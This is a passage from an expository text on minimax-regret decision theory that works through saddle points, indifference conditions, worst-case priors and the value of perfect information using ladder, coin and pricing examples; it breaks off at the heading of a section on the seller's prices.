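The larger-number game has unlimited strategies, so its failure may not seem surprising. Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 that fails even though each player only picks a number between 0 and 1. Say that nature picks s and the decision maker picks a. The decision maker wants to name a number above nature's, but by less than 1/2:

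- If a is above s by less than 1/2, nature pays the decision maker 1.
- If a equals s or s + 1/2, no one pays.
- In all other cases, the decision maker pays nature 1.

Aspect and Ewerhart report that the highest average payment nature can guarantee is 1/3, for example by picking 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The lowest cap the decision maker can guarantee on the average payment is 3/7, by naming 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Both players can attain their values, but these differ by 2/21, so there is no saddle point.

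The problem comes from sudden jumps in the payoff. Each player wants to bid above the other and as close to 1/2 as possible while staying below it, but no number below 1/2 is the closest to it. If one player commits to a mixture first, the other can always exploit it.

The game still has no value when its payments are converted into regrets. If nature's number is below 1, a decision maker who knew it could collect 1, so the regret is the payment plus 1. If nature's number is 1, the best they could do is match it and pay nothing, so the regret equals the payment. The upper value of this regret game is 6/5 and the lower value is 1.

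The decision maker can keep expected regret to 6/5 by naming 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. They can do no better, because nature, knowing their mixture, can get as close to 6/5 as it likes by picking 0 with probability 2/5, a number just below 1/2 with probability 1/5 and a number just below 1 with probability 2/5. If nature has to commit first, it can secure 1 by choosing with equal probability between 0 and a number just below 1. It cannot secure more, because against any mixture of nature's, the decision maker can name a number just below 1/2 or one just below 1, and the expected regrets of these replies add up to 2 in the limit, so one of them is at most 1.

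If only finitely many evenly spaced numbers are allowed, von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value, but that value depends on the grid. Using the original payments, Aspect and Ewerhart found a value of 2/5 when the interval has an even number of steps, four or more, and 3/7 when it has an odd number, five or more. The value therefore does not converge as the grid is refined. When they adjusted the payments slightly to suit an odd grid, they could also get 1/3 or 1/2, and 1/2 lies outside the range between the original game's two values. A saddle point on a grid is therefore weak evidence about a continuous problem whose regrets jump.

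The failure is also fragile, because the two values differ only when the winning margin is exactly 1/2. The game has a value of 1/3 if the margin is between 1/2 and 1, and a value of 1/2 if it is between 1/3 and 1/2.

### A value but no worst-case distribution

A saddle point can also fail to exist when the upper and lower values agree. The standard example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution, where the state is the mean θ and can be any real number. The decision maker sees n independent observations with known variance σ², estimates θ, and loses the squared error. Someone who knew θ would lose nothing, so this loss is also the regret.

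Naming the sample mean has an expected regret of σ²/n whatever θ is. The upper value is therefore at most σ²/n. Now let nature draw θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The best reply is to shrink the sample mean towards 0, and its expected regret is

1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

If σ²/n is 1, the lowest average regret any rule can achieve is 0.5 for τ² = 1, 0.9 for τ² = 9 and 0.99 for τ² = 99. Nature can bring this average as close to σ²/n as it likes by spreading θ ever more widely, so the upper and lower values are both σ²/n. The sample mean is a minimax-regret rule because any other rule's largest regret is at least its average regret under each of these priors.

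Yet against every prior, some rule has an expected regret below σ²/n, because, as Hoff explains, the sample mean is not the best reply to any prior. For priors with finite variance, this follows from the fact that the best reply under squared error is the average of θ given the data. If the sample mean T were that average, the mean of T · θ would equal the mean of T². The mean of T · θ also equals the mean of θ², because T equals θ on average, whatever θ is. The mean of (T − θ)² would then be zero, but it is σ²/n.

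Nature's side lacks compactness. As τ² grows, the probability that θ lies in any bounded interval shrinks to zero, so the priors do not approach a probability distribution. The decision maker's side does not have this problem. Delatte shows that under mild conditions on the acts, the loss and the distribution of the data, the upper and lower values are equal and a minimax rule exists, however large the set of states. A worst-case prior requires further conditions. One sufficient set is that nature's permitted priors form a closed set, some sequence of them approaches the lower value without probability escaping to infinity, and the lowest expected regret against a prior does not suddenly drop in the limit.

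Confining θ to a bounded interval restores the saddle point. Bickel, in *Minimax Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, considers a single observation with variance 1 and a mean between −m and m. For large m, the value is approximately

1 − π²/m²

where π is the usual constant. With m = 10 this is about 0.90. One might expect the worst-case distribution to be uniform over the interval, but Bickel finds that it is close to one with density (1/m) · cos²(πθ/2m), which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. As the interval widens, the value rises towards 1 and this distribution flattens out, until on the whole line there is nothing left for nature to play.

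Hoff shows that if the variance is also unknown and has no upper limit, every rule has an infinite largest regret. Every rule is then trivially a minimax-regret rule, so the criterion cannot help the decision maker choose among them. Capping the variance at any finite number M makes the sample mean minimax again, with a largest expected regret of M/n.

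## Which conditions pin down a mixed saddle point?

In a finite regret game, a short list of equations and inequalities determines which mixtures form a saddle point, and in small problems one can solve them by hand. Write R(x, s) for the expected regret of the mixture x in state s, and R(a, y) for the expected regret of act a when nature plays the mixture y. Savage proves that x₀ and y₀ form a saddle point with value V exactly when

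R(x₀, s) ≤ V ≤ R(a, y₀), for every state s and every act a

The left inequality means that x₀ keeps expected regret at or below V in every state. The right one means that no act has expected regret below V against y₀.

Some of these inequalities must be equalities. The expected regret at the saddle point is V, and it is also the average of R(x₀, s) over the states, weighted by y₀(s). If none of the numbers in an average exceeds V, the average can equal V only if every number with positive weight equals V. The same argument works for acts. At a saddle point, therefore:

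- Every act in the decision maker's support has expected regret V against nature's mixture, and every other act has at least V.
- Every state in nature's support gives expected regret V under the decision maker's mixture, and every other state gives at most V.

The equalities are the indifference conditions. The inequalities are also needed, because a pair of mixtures can satisfy every indifference condition on its supports and still not be a saddle point.

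### Each player's probabilities come from the other's indifference

Let x be the probability that the person throws the ladder away, and y the probability that it is defective. Both states are in nature's support, so they must give the same expected regret:

9(1 − x) = 2x, which gives x = 9/11

Both acts are in the person's support, so they too must have the same expected regret:

2(1 − y) = 9y, which gives y = 2/11

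These are the mixtures that the linear programs gave, and the common regret is again V = 18/11.

The person's probability comes from the equation that makes nature indifferent, and nature's comes from the equation that makes the person indifferent. If the ladder is defective with probability 2/11, every mixture of the two acts has the same expected regret, so comparing the acts gives the person no reason to throw the ladder away with probability 9/11 rather than any other. The reason to choose 9/11 is that nature could otherwise raise expected regret above 18/11, by making the ladder sound if the person threw it away more often than that, or defective if the person threw it away less often.

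Suppose the injury costs 100 units instead of 10, so that using a defective ladder has a regret of 99. The person now throws the ladder away with probability 99/101, as one would expect. Oddly, nature makes it defective with probability only 2/101, down from 2/11, although a defect has become far more damaging. If nature had stayed at 2/11, the person would have thrown the ladder away every time, for an expected regret of 18/11, or about 1.64. The expected regret at the new saddle point is higher, at 198/101, or about 1.96.

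Savage gives the general solution for two acts and two states. Let the first act be best in state 1 and the second in state 2. Write α for the regret of the first act in state 2 and β for the regret of the second act in state 1, both positive. Then

probability of the first act = β / (α + β)

probability of state 1 = α / (α + β)

V = αβ / (α + β)

For the ladder, with state 1 as "defective", α is 2 and β is 9. A decision maker who cannot randomise can limit the largest regret only to the smaller of α and β. By the formula, V lies between half that number and the full number, so with two acts and two states, randomising can at most halve the largest expected regret. Randomising achieves this in the even-money bet, where α and β are both 1. It reduces the largest expected regret by 18% for the ladder, and by only 2% when the injury costs 100.

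Nature's probabilities can also be found from the payoffs, because two acts with equal expected regret against a fixed distribution also have equal expected payoff. If the ladder is defective with probability 2/11, using it has an expected payoff of 9/11 − 20/11 = −1, the same as throwing it away. The person's own probabilities, however, depend on the regrets.

A state can be bad for the person and still be outside nature's support. Suppose we add a state in which the ladder is only wobbly, so throwing it away still has a payoff of −1 and using it has a payoff of −4. The regrets in this state are 0 for throwing it away and 3 for using it. Under the person's mixture, the expected regret is 3 × 2/11 = 6/11, well below 18/11, so the old saddle point is still a saddle point, with nature giving the new state probability zero.

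### Acts as lines

With only two states, a graph can show all of this. The horizontal axis is the probability y that the ladder is defective, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is expected regret. Each act is a straight line. The line for throwing the ladder away falls from 2 to 0, and the line for using it rises from 0 to 9.

For each y, the person's best reply is the act with the lower line. These lower segments form the lower envelope, which in a regret game always starts and ends at zero because each state has an act with no regret. Here the envelope rises along "use it" and falls along "throw it away". Nature chooses y to reach the envelope's highest point, where the lines cross at y = 2/11 and a height of 18/11.

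The expected regret of a mixture of the two acts is also a straight line through the crossing point. If that line slopes, one of its ends lies above 18/11, and nature can choose that end. The minimax-regret strategy is therefore the mixture whose line is flat. If x is the probability of the act whose line has slope −2, the mixture's line has slope −2x + 9(1 − x), which is zero at x = 9/11.

LaValle (2020), in *Computation of randomized saddle points*, draws the companion graph for the player who minimises. The horizontal axis is that player's own probability, each pure strategy of the opponent is a line, and the solution is the lowest point of the upper envelope. For the ladder, the lines are 9(1 − x) and 2x, which cross at x = 9/11. With more than two acts, the graph needs more dimensions, but the upper envelope is still bowl-shaped. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*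 (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proves this even for infinitely many states. A mixture that no small adjustment improves is therefore a minimax-regret strategy.

### Why indifference is not enough

The person now has a third act. For a fee of 0.5, an expert will inspect the ladder and report without error whether it is sound. The person then does whatever is best, so inspection has a regret of 0.5 in both states.

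| Regret | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 0 | 2 |
| Use it | 9 | 0 |
| Have it inspected | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Equalising the first two acts as before would give the old answer. The mixture with probabilities 9/11 and 2/11 still has an expected regret of 18/11 in both states, and throwing the ladder away and using it still have equal expected regret against nature's old mixture. All the indifference conditions hold, but the answer is wrong because the unused act has an expected regret of 0.5 against that mixture, far below 18/11.

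The true value is 0.5, and the person has the ladder inspected for certain. Nature's mixture only has to make sure that neither of the other acts does better than inspection:

2(1 − y) ≥ 0.5, so y is at most 3/4

9y ≥ 0.5, so y is at least 1/18

Any probability of a defect from 1/18 to 3/4 is therefore a worst case. On the graph, inspection is a flat line at 0.5 that cuts off the top of the old envelope and leaves a plateau. The person would choose inspection at any fee below 18/11. Above that fee, the line lies above the old envelope's peak, so the old saddle point returns.

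### Which strategies can appear in a saddle point at all

When a game has many saddle points, the indifference conditions constrain all of them. Savage proves that if at least one worst-case distribution gives a state positive probability, then expected regret in that state is exactly V under every minimax-regret strategy.

To prove this, let y be a worst-case distribution that gives positive probability to state s, and let x be any minimax-regret strategy. Because y is a worst case, R(x, y) is at least V. But R(x, y) is the average of the regrets R(x, t), weighted by y, and none of them exceeds V because x is a minimax-regret strategy. So every regret with positive weight, including R(x, s), equals V.

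The same holds with the players exchanged. If some minimax-regret strategy uses an act, the act has expected regret V against every worst-case distribution. Once inspection is available, no minimax-regret strategy gives using the ladder any probability. Using it has an expected regret of 0.5, the same as inspection, when the ladder is defective with probability 1/18, but more than 0.5 at every other worst-case distribution.

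Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, prove the converse for finite games. If a state gives regret V under every minimax-regret strategy, some worst-case distribution uses it. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, calls this the equalizer theorem and proves it by separating a point from a cone, an argument that one can restate with the Farkas lemma from the duality proof:

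1. Take a state t and look for non-negative weights q(s), with q(t) at least 1, such that the sum over s of q(s) · [r(a, s) − V] is at least zero for every act a. Dividing such weights by their total would turn them into a worst-case distribution that uses t.
2. If no such weights exist, the lemma supplies non-negative weights f(a) for which the sum over a of f(a) · [r(a, s) − V] is at most zero in every state and below zero in state t.
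3. The weights f(a) cannot all be zero, so dividing them by their total gives a mixture of acts. Its expected regret is at most V everywhere and below V in state t.
4. That mixture is a minimax-regret strategy under which t gives less than V, which contradicts the assumption about t.

So each state either has positive probability under some worst-case distribution or has expected regret strictly below V under some minimax-regret strategy, but never both. Likewise, each act either has positive probability in some minimax-regret strategy or has expected regret strictly above V under some worst-case distribution, but never both.

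The converse can fail with infinitely many strategies, and Shapley and colleagues collect examples. In a simple game of this kind, nature picks a number s and the decision maker picks a number a, both between 0 and 1, and the decision maker pays a² − sa. The only saddle point is at zero for both. If nature's number were positive on average, the decision maker could pick half that average and make the expected payment negative. When the decision maker picks zero, the payment is zero whatever nature picks, so all of nature's numbers do equally well against the decision maker's only optimal strategy, even though zero is the only one nature can use at a saddle point.

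### Guess, solve and check

The conditions turn Savage's advice to guess and verify into a routine:

1. Guess which acts and which states are in the supports.
2. Find the decision maker's probabilities by making all the guessed states give the same expected regret, and nature's by making all the guessed acts have the same expected regret. Each set of probabilities must add up to 1.
3. Reject the guess if any probability comes out negative.
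4. Check that no unused act has an expected regret below the common value, and that no unused state gives one above it.

If the guess passes, the two mixtures form a saddle point. The two sets of equations give the same value for V, because both values equal the expected regret when the players use these mixtures against each other. Savage starts by guessing that nature uses every state. This is often right in statistical problems, and the minimax-regret strategy then has the same expected regret in every state.

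Replacing inspection with a cheap repair shows how a guess can fail. The person can strap up the ladder at a cost of 1 and then use it, for a payoff of 0 if it was sound and −4 if it was defective. The regrets are 1 and 3. Nature must mix because no act is best in both states. The person must then mix too, because no single act has the same regret in both. The lines for the three acts do not meet at one point, so there are three pairs of acts to try.

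| Acts guessed | Person's probabilities | Probability of a defect | Common regret | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away, use | 9/11, 2/11 | 2/11 | 18/11 | Fails: strapping has regret 15/11 |
| Use, strap | −2/7, 9/7 | 1/7 | 9/7 | Fails: negative probability |
| Throw away, strap | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/2 | Passes: using has regret 9/4 |

So the person tosses a fair coin to choose between throwing the ladder away and strapping it up, and V is 3/2. Even without the third guess, the two failed ones would bound V. In the first, the person's mixture is valid and keeps expected regret to at most 18/11 (about 1.64), so V cannot be higher. In the second, nature's mixture is valid and no act has expected regret below 9/7 (about 1.29) against it, so V cannot be lower.

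### The three coins

Symmetry can replace most of the guesswork in finding a mixed saddle point. In Savage's three-coin problem, the person guesses the denomination of the odd coin, and pays 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for a look at one coin. There are six states, since any of the three coins may be the odd one and it may be a penny or a dime. Of the 14 pure acts, two are to guess "penny" or "dime" without looking. The other 12 are to look at a particular coin and follow one of four rules: always guess "penny", always guess "dime", name the denomination seen, or name the opposite one.

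Renumbering the coins, or swapping pennies and dimes, only reorders the rows and columns of the regret table. The payoff table lacks the second symmetry because of the tax and the bonus. If a strategy is minimax-regret, so is each relabelled version of it, and so is the average of all the versions, since averaging cannot raise the largest expected regret. Savage concludes that some minimax-regret strategy treats all the coins and both denominations alike, and that some worst-case distribution does too.

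Relabelling can turn any of the six states into any other, so the only symmetric distribution gives each a probability of 1/6. No equations are needed on nature's side. V is the lowest expected regret that any act has against this distribution:

| Act | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Guess without looking | 8 × 1/2 = 4 |
| Look, then ignore what was seen | 1 + 8 × 1/2 = 5 |
| Look, then name the denomination seen | 1 + 8 × 2/3 = 6 1/3 |
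| Look, then name the opposite denomination | 1 + 8 × 1/3 = 3 2/3 |

The last rule goes wrong only if the person looks at the odd coin, so V is 3 2/3. If the person always looks at the first coin, nature can make that the odd one, and the regret is 9. The person must therefore choose the coin at random, each with probability 1/3, and then the expected regret is 3 2/3 in all six states. Savage thought any practising statistician would do the same.

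No other strategy achieves this. The person can use only the three acts that tie at 3 2/3, and if they looked at one coin with a probability above 1/3, the regret would exceed 3 2/3 whenever that coin was the odd one. Nature has more than one optimal strategy. Each coin must be the odd one with probability 1/3, or else looking at the coin least likely to be odd would have a regret below 3 2/3. But the odd coin can be a penny with any probability from 11/24 to 13/24, because within that range guessing without looking still has a regret of at least 8 × 11/24 = 3 2/3. The denomination may also depend on which coin is odd, as long as the overall probability of a penny stays in that range.

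### How many strategies a saddle point needs

The decision maker never needs to mix more acts than there are states. Raghavan presents a theorem on this from David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick's 1954 work on games with finitely many states. The theorem also covers infinitely many acts if regrets are bounded and the set of regret combinations that mixtures can produce is closed.

Each act can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its regrets in the different states. In the repair example, throwing the ladder away is the point (0, 2), using it is (9, 0) and strapping it up is (3, 1). Mixtures fill the triangle between these points. As c increases, the region where both coordinates are at most c first touches the triangle at (3/2, 3/2), the midpoint of the edge between throwing away and strapping up. This point minimises the larger coordinate. With two states, a point on the boundary lies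 on an edge and so needs at most two acts, and with m states it needs at most m.

We can also find nature's mixture from the touching point. It is the set of weights that gives every point on the edge the same average regret, here 1/4 and 3/4 as before.

In finite games the same limit applies to nature, which never needs more states than there are acts. If the person has only two acts, two states are enough for a worst-case distribution, however many states are possible. Either player may also have optimal mixtures that use more acts or states than necessary. In the coin problem, for example, nature can use all six states, but four are enough. It can make the first coin an odd penny with probability 1/3, the second an odd dime with probability 1/3, and the third an odd penny with probability 1/8 or an odd dime with probability 5/24. Three states are not enough, because the odd coin would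 then be one denomination with probability at least 2/3, and guessing that denomination without looking would have a regret of at most 8/3.

In 1950, Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow gave a sharper result, which Raghavan proves. An optimal mixture is extreme if it is not an average of two other optimal mixtures. A finite game has finitely many extreme mixtures, and every optimal mixture is an average of them. When V is not zero, each pair of extreme mixtures comes from a block of the table with as many acts as states, on which all the indifference equations hold and have only one solution. In a regret game, V is zero only if some act is best in every state, so the theorem covers every case of interest. The theorem also implies that if all the regrets are rational numbers, so are V and the probabilities in every extreme mixture.

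The square block may include strategies with probability zero. When inspection is available, the person uses only one act, but nature's extreme mixtures still come from two-by-two blocks. The mixture at 1/18 comes from the block that pairs inspection with using the ladder, and the mixture at 3/4 comes from the block that pairs inspection with throwing the ladder away.

One could therefore solve any finite game by trying every square block. A table with three acts and two states has only 9, but the coin problem has 38,759 and a ten-by-ten table has 184,755. Without symmetry or a good guess, solving a larger table requires an algorithm.

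### When the saddle point is unique

Shapley and colleagues prove that if a finite game has only one saddle point, both players use the same number of pure strategies there. More generally, the number of acts that appear in at least one minimax-regret strategy, minus the dimension of the set of such strategies, equals the same difference for states and worst-case distributions. The dimension is the number of directions in which the strategies can vary. The difference is 1 with inspection (1 − 0 for the person and 2 − 1 for nature) and 3 in the coin problem (3 − 0 and 6 − 3).

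They also show that uniqueness is the normal case. An arbitrarily small change to the entries can give any table a unique saddle point, and a unique saddle point stays unique under sufficiently small changes. The inspection example loses its plateau when the two regrets of inspection differ. If inspection has a regret of 0.5 when the ladder is defective and 0.6 when it is sound, the person has the ladder inspected with probability 90/91 and uses it untested with probability 1/91. The only worst-case distribution then makes the ladder defective with probability 6/91, or about 7%. If the two regrets are swapped, the person has the ladder inspected with probability 20/21 and otherwise throws it away, and the probability of a defect rises to 5/7, or about 71%. V changes only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57.

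The theorem on small changes allows every entry to vary freely, but a regret table must keep a zero in each column. This leads to an exception when a single act is strictly best in every state. Every distribution over states is then a worst case, and small changes to the payoffs leave that act strictly best.

Guessing and checking finds one saddle point but does not show that there are no others. Shapley (1951), in *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game*, gives a three-part test for ruling out others. First, every pure strategy must either appear in one of the optimal mixtures found so far or do strictly worse than V against one of them. Second, the sets of optimal mixtures must have the dimensions that the table implies. Third, at every edge of each set, either a probability must have reached zero or one of the opponent's unused strategies must be about to become profitable.

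In a four-by-four example with value 3/2, Shapley starts with two optimal mixtures for one player and one for the other. The first check fails because one column is neither used nor beaten, and looking for the reason produces a new mixture. The later checks produce two more, for a total of four extreme mixtures for one player and two for the other. The ladder problem with inspection passes at once. Inspection is used, and the other two acts do worse than 0.5 against some worst-case distribution. Nature's range runs from 1/18 to 3/4, because using the ladder would do better than 0.5 below that range and throwing it away would do better than 0.5 above it.

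## What does nature's worst-case distribution mean?

In the ladder game, nature makes the ladder defective with probability 2/11, the probability at which learning the ladder's true condition would be most valuable to the person. In any finite regret game, nature's worst-case distribution maximises the value of perfect information.

### The value of perfect information

Take someone who accepts a distribution y over states and maximises expected payoff. Without further information, the best they can expect is

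U(y) = max over a of [ sum over s of y(s) · u(a, s) ]

If they could learn the state before choosing, they would pick the best act in each state and expect the average of the best attainable payoffs c(s). The difference is the expected value of perfect information, the most that this person would pay to learn the state:

EVPI(y) = [ sum over s of y(s) · c(s) ] − U(y)

The act with the highest expected payoff leaves the smallest difference, so

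EVPI(y) = min over a of [ sum over s of y(s) · (c(s) − u(a, s)) ] = min over a of R(a, y)

The right-hand side is the smallest expected regret the decision maker can achieve under y. Nature's saddle-point strategy maximises it, so V is the highest value perfect information can have under any distribution.

Someone who learns the ladder's condition before choosing will throw it away if it is defective and use it if it is sound. At nature's probabilities, their expected payoff is −1 × 2/11 + 1 × 9/11 = 7/11. Without the information, both acts have an expected payoff of −1, so the information is worth 18/11, which is V. If the probability of a defect were only 1/100, perfect information would be worth 0.09, because the person would use the ladder anyway and would nearly always be right.

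The value of perfect information under a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of its values under each. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the ladder comes from a good batch with no defects or a bad batch in which 4/11 are defective. Perfect information is worth 0 for a ladder from the good batch and 14/11 for one from the bad batch, an average of 7/11. If the decision maker does not know the batch, the chance of a defect is 2/11 and perfect information is worth 18/11. The difference of 1 is the value of learning the batch, which is part of what perfect information reveals.

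V is also the most that a minimax-regret decision maker with no distribution over the states would pay to learn the state. Suppose the information has a fee of f. Buying it and then choosing the best act has a regret of f in every state. If f is below V, the decision maker buys for certain, because every act chosen without the information has an expected regret of at least V against nature's worst-case distribution. If f is above V, they never buy. This is why the person was willing to pay the expert any fee below 18/11 to inspect the ladder. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) similarly supports judging decision rules by their maximum regret because it measures how much not knowing the state lowers the quality of decisions.

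### A Bayes choice without a belief

A Bayes choice against a distribution maximises expected payoff under it. At a saddle point, the decision maker's strategy has the least expected regret against nature's distribution, and so the highest expected payoff. A minimax-regret strategy is therefore a Bayes choice against every worst-case distribution, although the decision maker need not state any probabilities.

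The decision maker need not believe the worst-case distribution. Unlike a Bayesian's prior, it is derived from the problem itself, as Lim and Park stress, and it depends on the criterion and the available decision rules. In the ladder example, raising the cost of an injury from 10 to 100 lowered nature's probability of a defect from 2/11 to 2/101. Offering an inspection for 0.5 replaced the single probability 2/11 with a range from 1/18 to 3/4. Neither change is evidence about the ladder, so neither should affect how likely anyone thinks a defect is.

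The worst-case distribution can even depend on how much data the decision maker is going to collect. For the Hodges–Lehmann coin problem with n tosses, Kempthorne gives a worst-case distribution for the probability of heads p, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2. It is symmetric around 1/2, but its shape changes with n:

| Tosses | Nature's distribution of p | Standard deviation |
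|---|---|---|
| 1 | piled up near 0 and 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | uniform | 0.29 |
| 100 | bell-shaped around 1/2 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | narrow bell around 1/2 | 0.05 |

Nobody's opinion of a coin should depend on how often they plan to toss it. The value of perfect information explains why nature's distribution does. The person will see the tosses in any case, so learning p is worth only what it adds to them. If nature uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to m/2, the person's best estimate after n tosses has an expected regret of

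m / [4(m + 1)(m + n)]

When m is small, the coin nearly always lands the same way, and a few tosses show which way. When m is large, the coin is almost certainly close to fair, so there is little to learn from tossing it. The expression is largest at m = √n, where it equals 1 / [4(1 + √n)²]. No distribution outside this family can force a higher expected regret, because the best estimate against the m = √n distribution has that same expected regret for every p.

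The worst-case distribution also depends on the penalty. Kempthorne considers squared error divided by p(1 − p), which penalises mistakes about lopsided coins more heavily. With this penalty, the uniform distribution is a worst case for any number of tosses.

Some worst-case distributions would be very strange things for an expert to believe. In a trial that compares J treatments, the true effects could be any J numbers, but *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) proves that nature has a worst-case distribution on at most J combinations of effects. With three drugs, an expert who believed that distribution would be certain that the truth was one of at most three exact combinations.

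The worst-case distribution is also not a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing. A uniform distribution would make the ladder defective with probability 1/2, and perfect information would then be worth only 1. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn by trial and error in an unknown environment. It reports that the worst-case prior depends on the setting, and that policies designed for it were more robust than policies designed for a uniform prior. This is a reason to use the worst-case prior to find a robust policy, but not to treat it as a forecast of which environment the agent will meet.

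Nature's worst-case prior depends on the decision problem, including its costs. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a planner who has one study of a policy and can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay for a second study before deciding. The minimax-regret rule is to pay for the second study if the first estimate is within some number of standard errors of zero. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that this range never widens as the second study becomes more expensive. For a Bayesian with a fixed prior, this follows immediately because the study's expected benefit stays the same while its cost rises. Minimax regret requires a separate proof because a new cost also changes nature's prior, and with it the expected benefit.

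One proposal is for researchers to report the cost at which the rule switches from a second study to an immediate decision. At that cost, the second study is worth exactly what it costs, when its value is calculated from nature's prior updated on the first estimate. For an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, the rule switches at a cost of 7% of the first study's standard error if the second study would reveal the policy's effect exactly, and 0.15% if it would be only as precise as the first. The cost and the standard error are both measured in units of welfare.

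The Bayes property may also fail to determine the choice, as with the ladder, where both acts are best replies to nature's distribution. It determines the choice only when there is a single best reply, and *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) uses this fact to prove that its treatment rules are unique.

### What nature looks for in the payoff game

Because the benchmark c(s) does not depend on the act, the decision maker's solution is also a Bayes choice in the payoff game. Nature's worst-case distribution in the payoff game minimises U(y), the expected payoff of the best act, whereas in the regret game it maximises the gap between U(y) and what someone who knew the state could expect.

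If y is the probability that the ladder is defective, U(y) is the larger of −1 and 1 − 11y. It falls to −1 at y = 2/11 and stays there, so every probability from 2/11 to 1 is a worst case in the payoff game. Over that range, the value of perfect information falls from 18/11 to 0, so the payoff game and the regret game share only the worst case at 2/11. Both acts are equally good there, so the same distribution can be paired with throwing the ladder away for certain in the payoff game and with probability 9/11 in the regret game.

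In Savage's three-coin problem, the payoff game and the regret game have no worst-case distribution in common. In the payoff game, the tax leads nature to make the odd coin a penny for certain, so perfect information is worth nothing. In the regret game, the odd coin is a penny with a probability between 11/24 and 13/24, and perfect information is worth 3 2/3.

The Hodges–Lehmann coin shows the same contrast. In the payoff game, nature picks a fair coin with certainty, which makes the next toss as unpredictable as possible but leaves nothing to learn about p. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose regret for a related reason. If nature could choose any prior in their payoff game, it could pick one that makes every reward zero, and all policies would do equally well.

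### Two ways to measure regret against a distribution

Regret against a distribution has two parts, which Kleine Buening and colleagues separate:

R(x, y) = EVPI(y) + [ U(y) − expected payoff of x under y ]

The first part of the expected regret comes from not knowing the state, and nobody who knows only y can avoid it. The second part comes from failing to choose the best act given y. If the ladder is equally likely to be defective or sound, the expected regret is 1 + 0 for throwing it away and 1 + 3.5 for using it.

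The regret game includes both parts, while Savage's alternative, which measures regret against the best reply to y, includes only the second. As the discussion of the minimax theorem showed, the alternative has the same upper value and minimax-regret strategies, but its lower value is zero, because the second part is zero when the decision maker plays a best reply to y.

Under the person's minimax-regret mixture, the full expected regret is 18/11 at every y, so the second part alone is 18/11 − EVPI(y). This is 18/11 when the ladder is certainly defective or certainly sound, and zero at y = 2/11. On the alternative measure, nature's old worst-case distribution is therefore the least damaging one against this mixture.

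The second part is convex in y, because U(y) is a maximum of linear functions and the expected payoff of x is linear. It is therefore largest at a corner of the set of distributions, where a single state is certain. Perfect information has no value there, so the two measures agree. Each strategy therefore has the same maximum regret on both measures, and the same strategies minimise it.

For any distribution, a Bayes choice makes the second part zero, so the lower value is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game therefore has no value if two possible environments share no optimal policy. A finite regret game has no value if no act is best in every state.

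### An unknown prior or a mathematical device?

The choice between these measures affects whether nature's mixture can be read as a real but unknown prior. Wald did not need that reading. He rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy of probability. In a 1939 paper that Giocoli quotes, he introduced a "hypothetical probability distribution" over states only because it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems".

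Savage discusses a later interpretation of Wald's, in which the states have probabilities but the decision maker has no idea what they are. Savage adds that "fictitious" would be closer to Wald's own view than "unknown". One would expect the choice between meaningless and unknown probabilities to make no practical difference, and in Wald's payoff game it makes none, because the expected loss under an unknown prior is the average of the losses in the separate states, which is what nature receives.

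Savage found that this interpretation no longer fits the game when losses are measured as regret. If y is a real prior, a person who knew it could expect U(y), so the regret from not knowing it is only the second part of the formula. The game's loss also includes the first part, EVPI(y). If every state has positive probability, the regret from not knowing y equals the game's loss only when one act is best in every state.

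The decision maker can still treat the prior as unknown, because the minimax-regret strategies are the same on either measure. But under that reading the game has no saddle point, so nature's worst-case distribution has no special role. Savage wrote that he saw no convincing interpretation of nature's mixtures, and that mathematical convenience seemed to be the basic reason for introducing them.

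The link with perfect information gives worst-case distributions a more definite meaning than Savage allowed, as long as the decision maker is compared with someone who knows the state, not someone who knows only the prior. A worst-case distribution is then one under which not knowing the state adds most to expected loss. It also proves that no strategy can guarantee an expected regret below V, even if everyone finds the distribution absurd as a description of the world.

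## How are the conditions solved when both players choose from a continuum?

With finitely many acts and states, the indifference conditions are ordinary equations for a list of probabilities. When both players choose from a continuum, the unknowns are two whole distributions, which one usually finds by differentiating the conditions. *Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) solves a pricing problem for which this takes a few lines.

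A seller has one item, which is worth nothing to them unsold, and faces one buyer. The buyer's valuation v is the most they would pay, and the seller knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The seller names a price p, and the buyer accepts if v is at least p. Prices are the acts and valuations are the states. A seller who knew v would charge exactly v, so the regret is the valuation minus the revenue:

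r(p, v) = v − p, if p ≤ v

r(p, v) = v, if p > v

*Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information* (Eren and Maglaras, 2008) describes the seller's task as hedging between pricing too low, which gives away revenue, and pricing too high, which loses the sale.

### The best fixed price

Suppose first that the seller must settle on one price. If v is 1, the regret is 1 − p. If v is just below p, the seller loses the sale and the regret is almost p. The worst case is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p, so the best fixed price is 1/2, with a maximum regret of 1/2. (Strictly, the regret from a lost sale only comes as close to p as one likes, because a buyer whose valuation equals the price still buys.)

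No price is best for every valuation, so there is no pure saddle point. Glicksberg's theorem does not guarantee a mixed one either, because the regret jumps where the valuation v equals the price p. One can still guess a pair of distributions and check directly that it is a saddle point.

### The seller's prices

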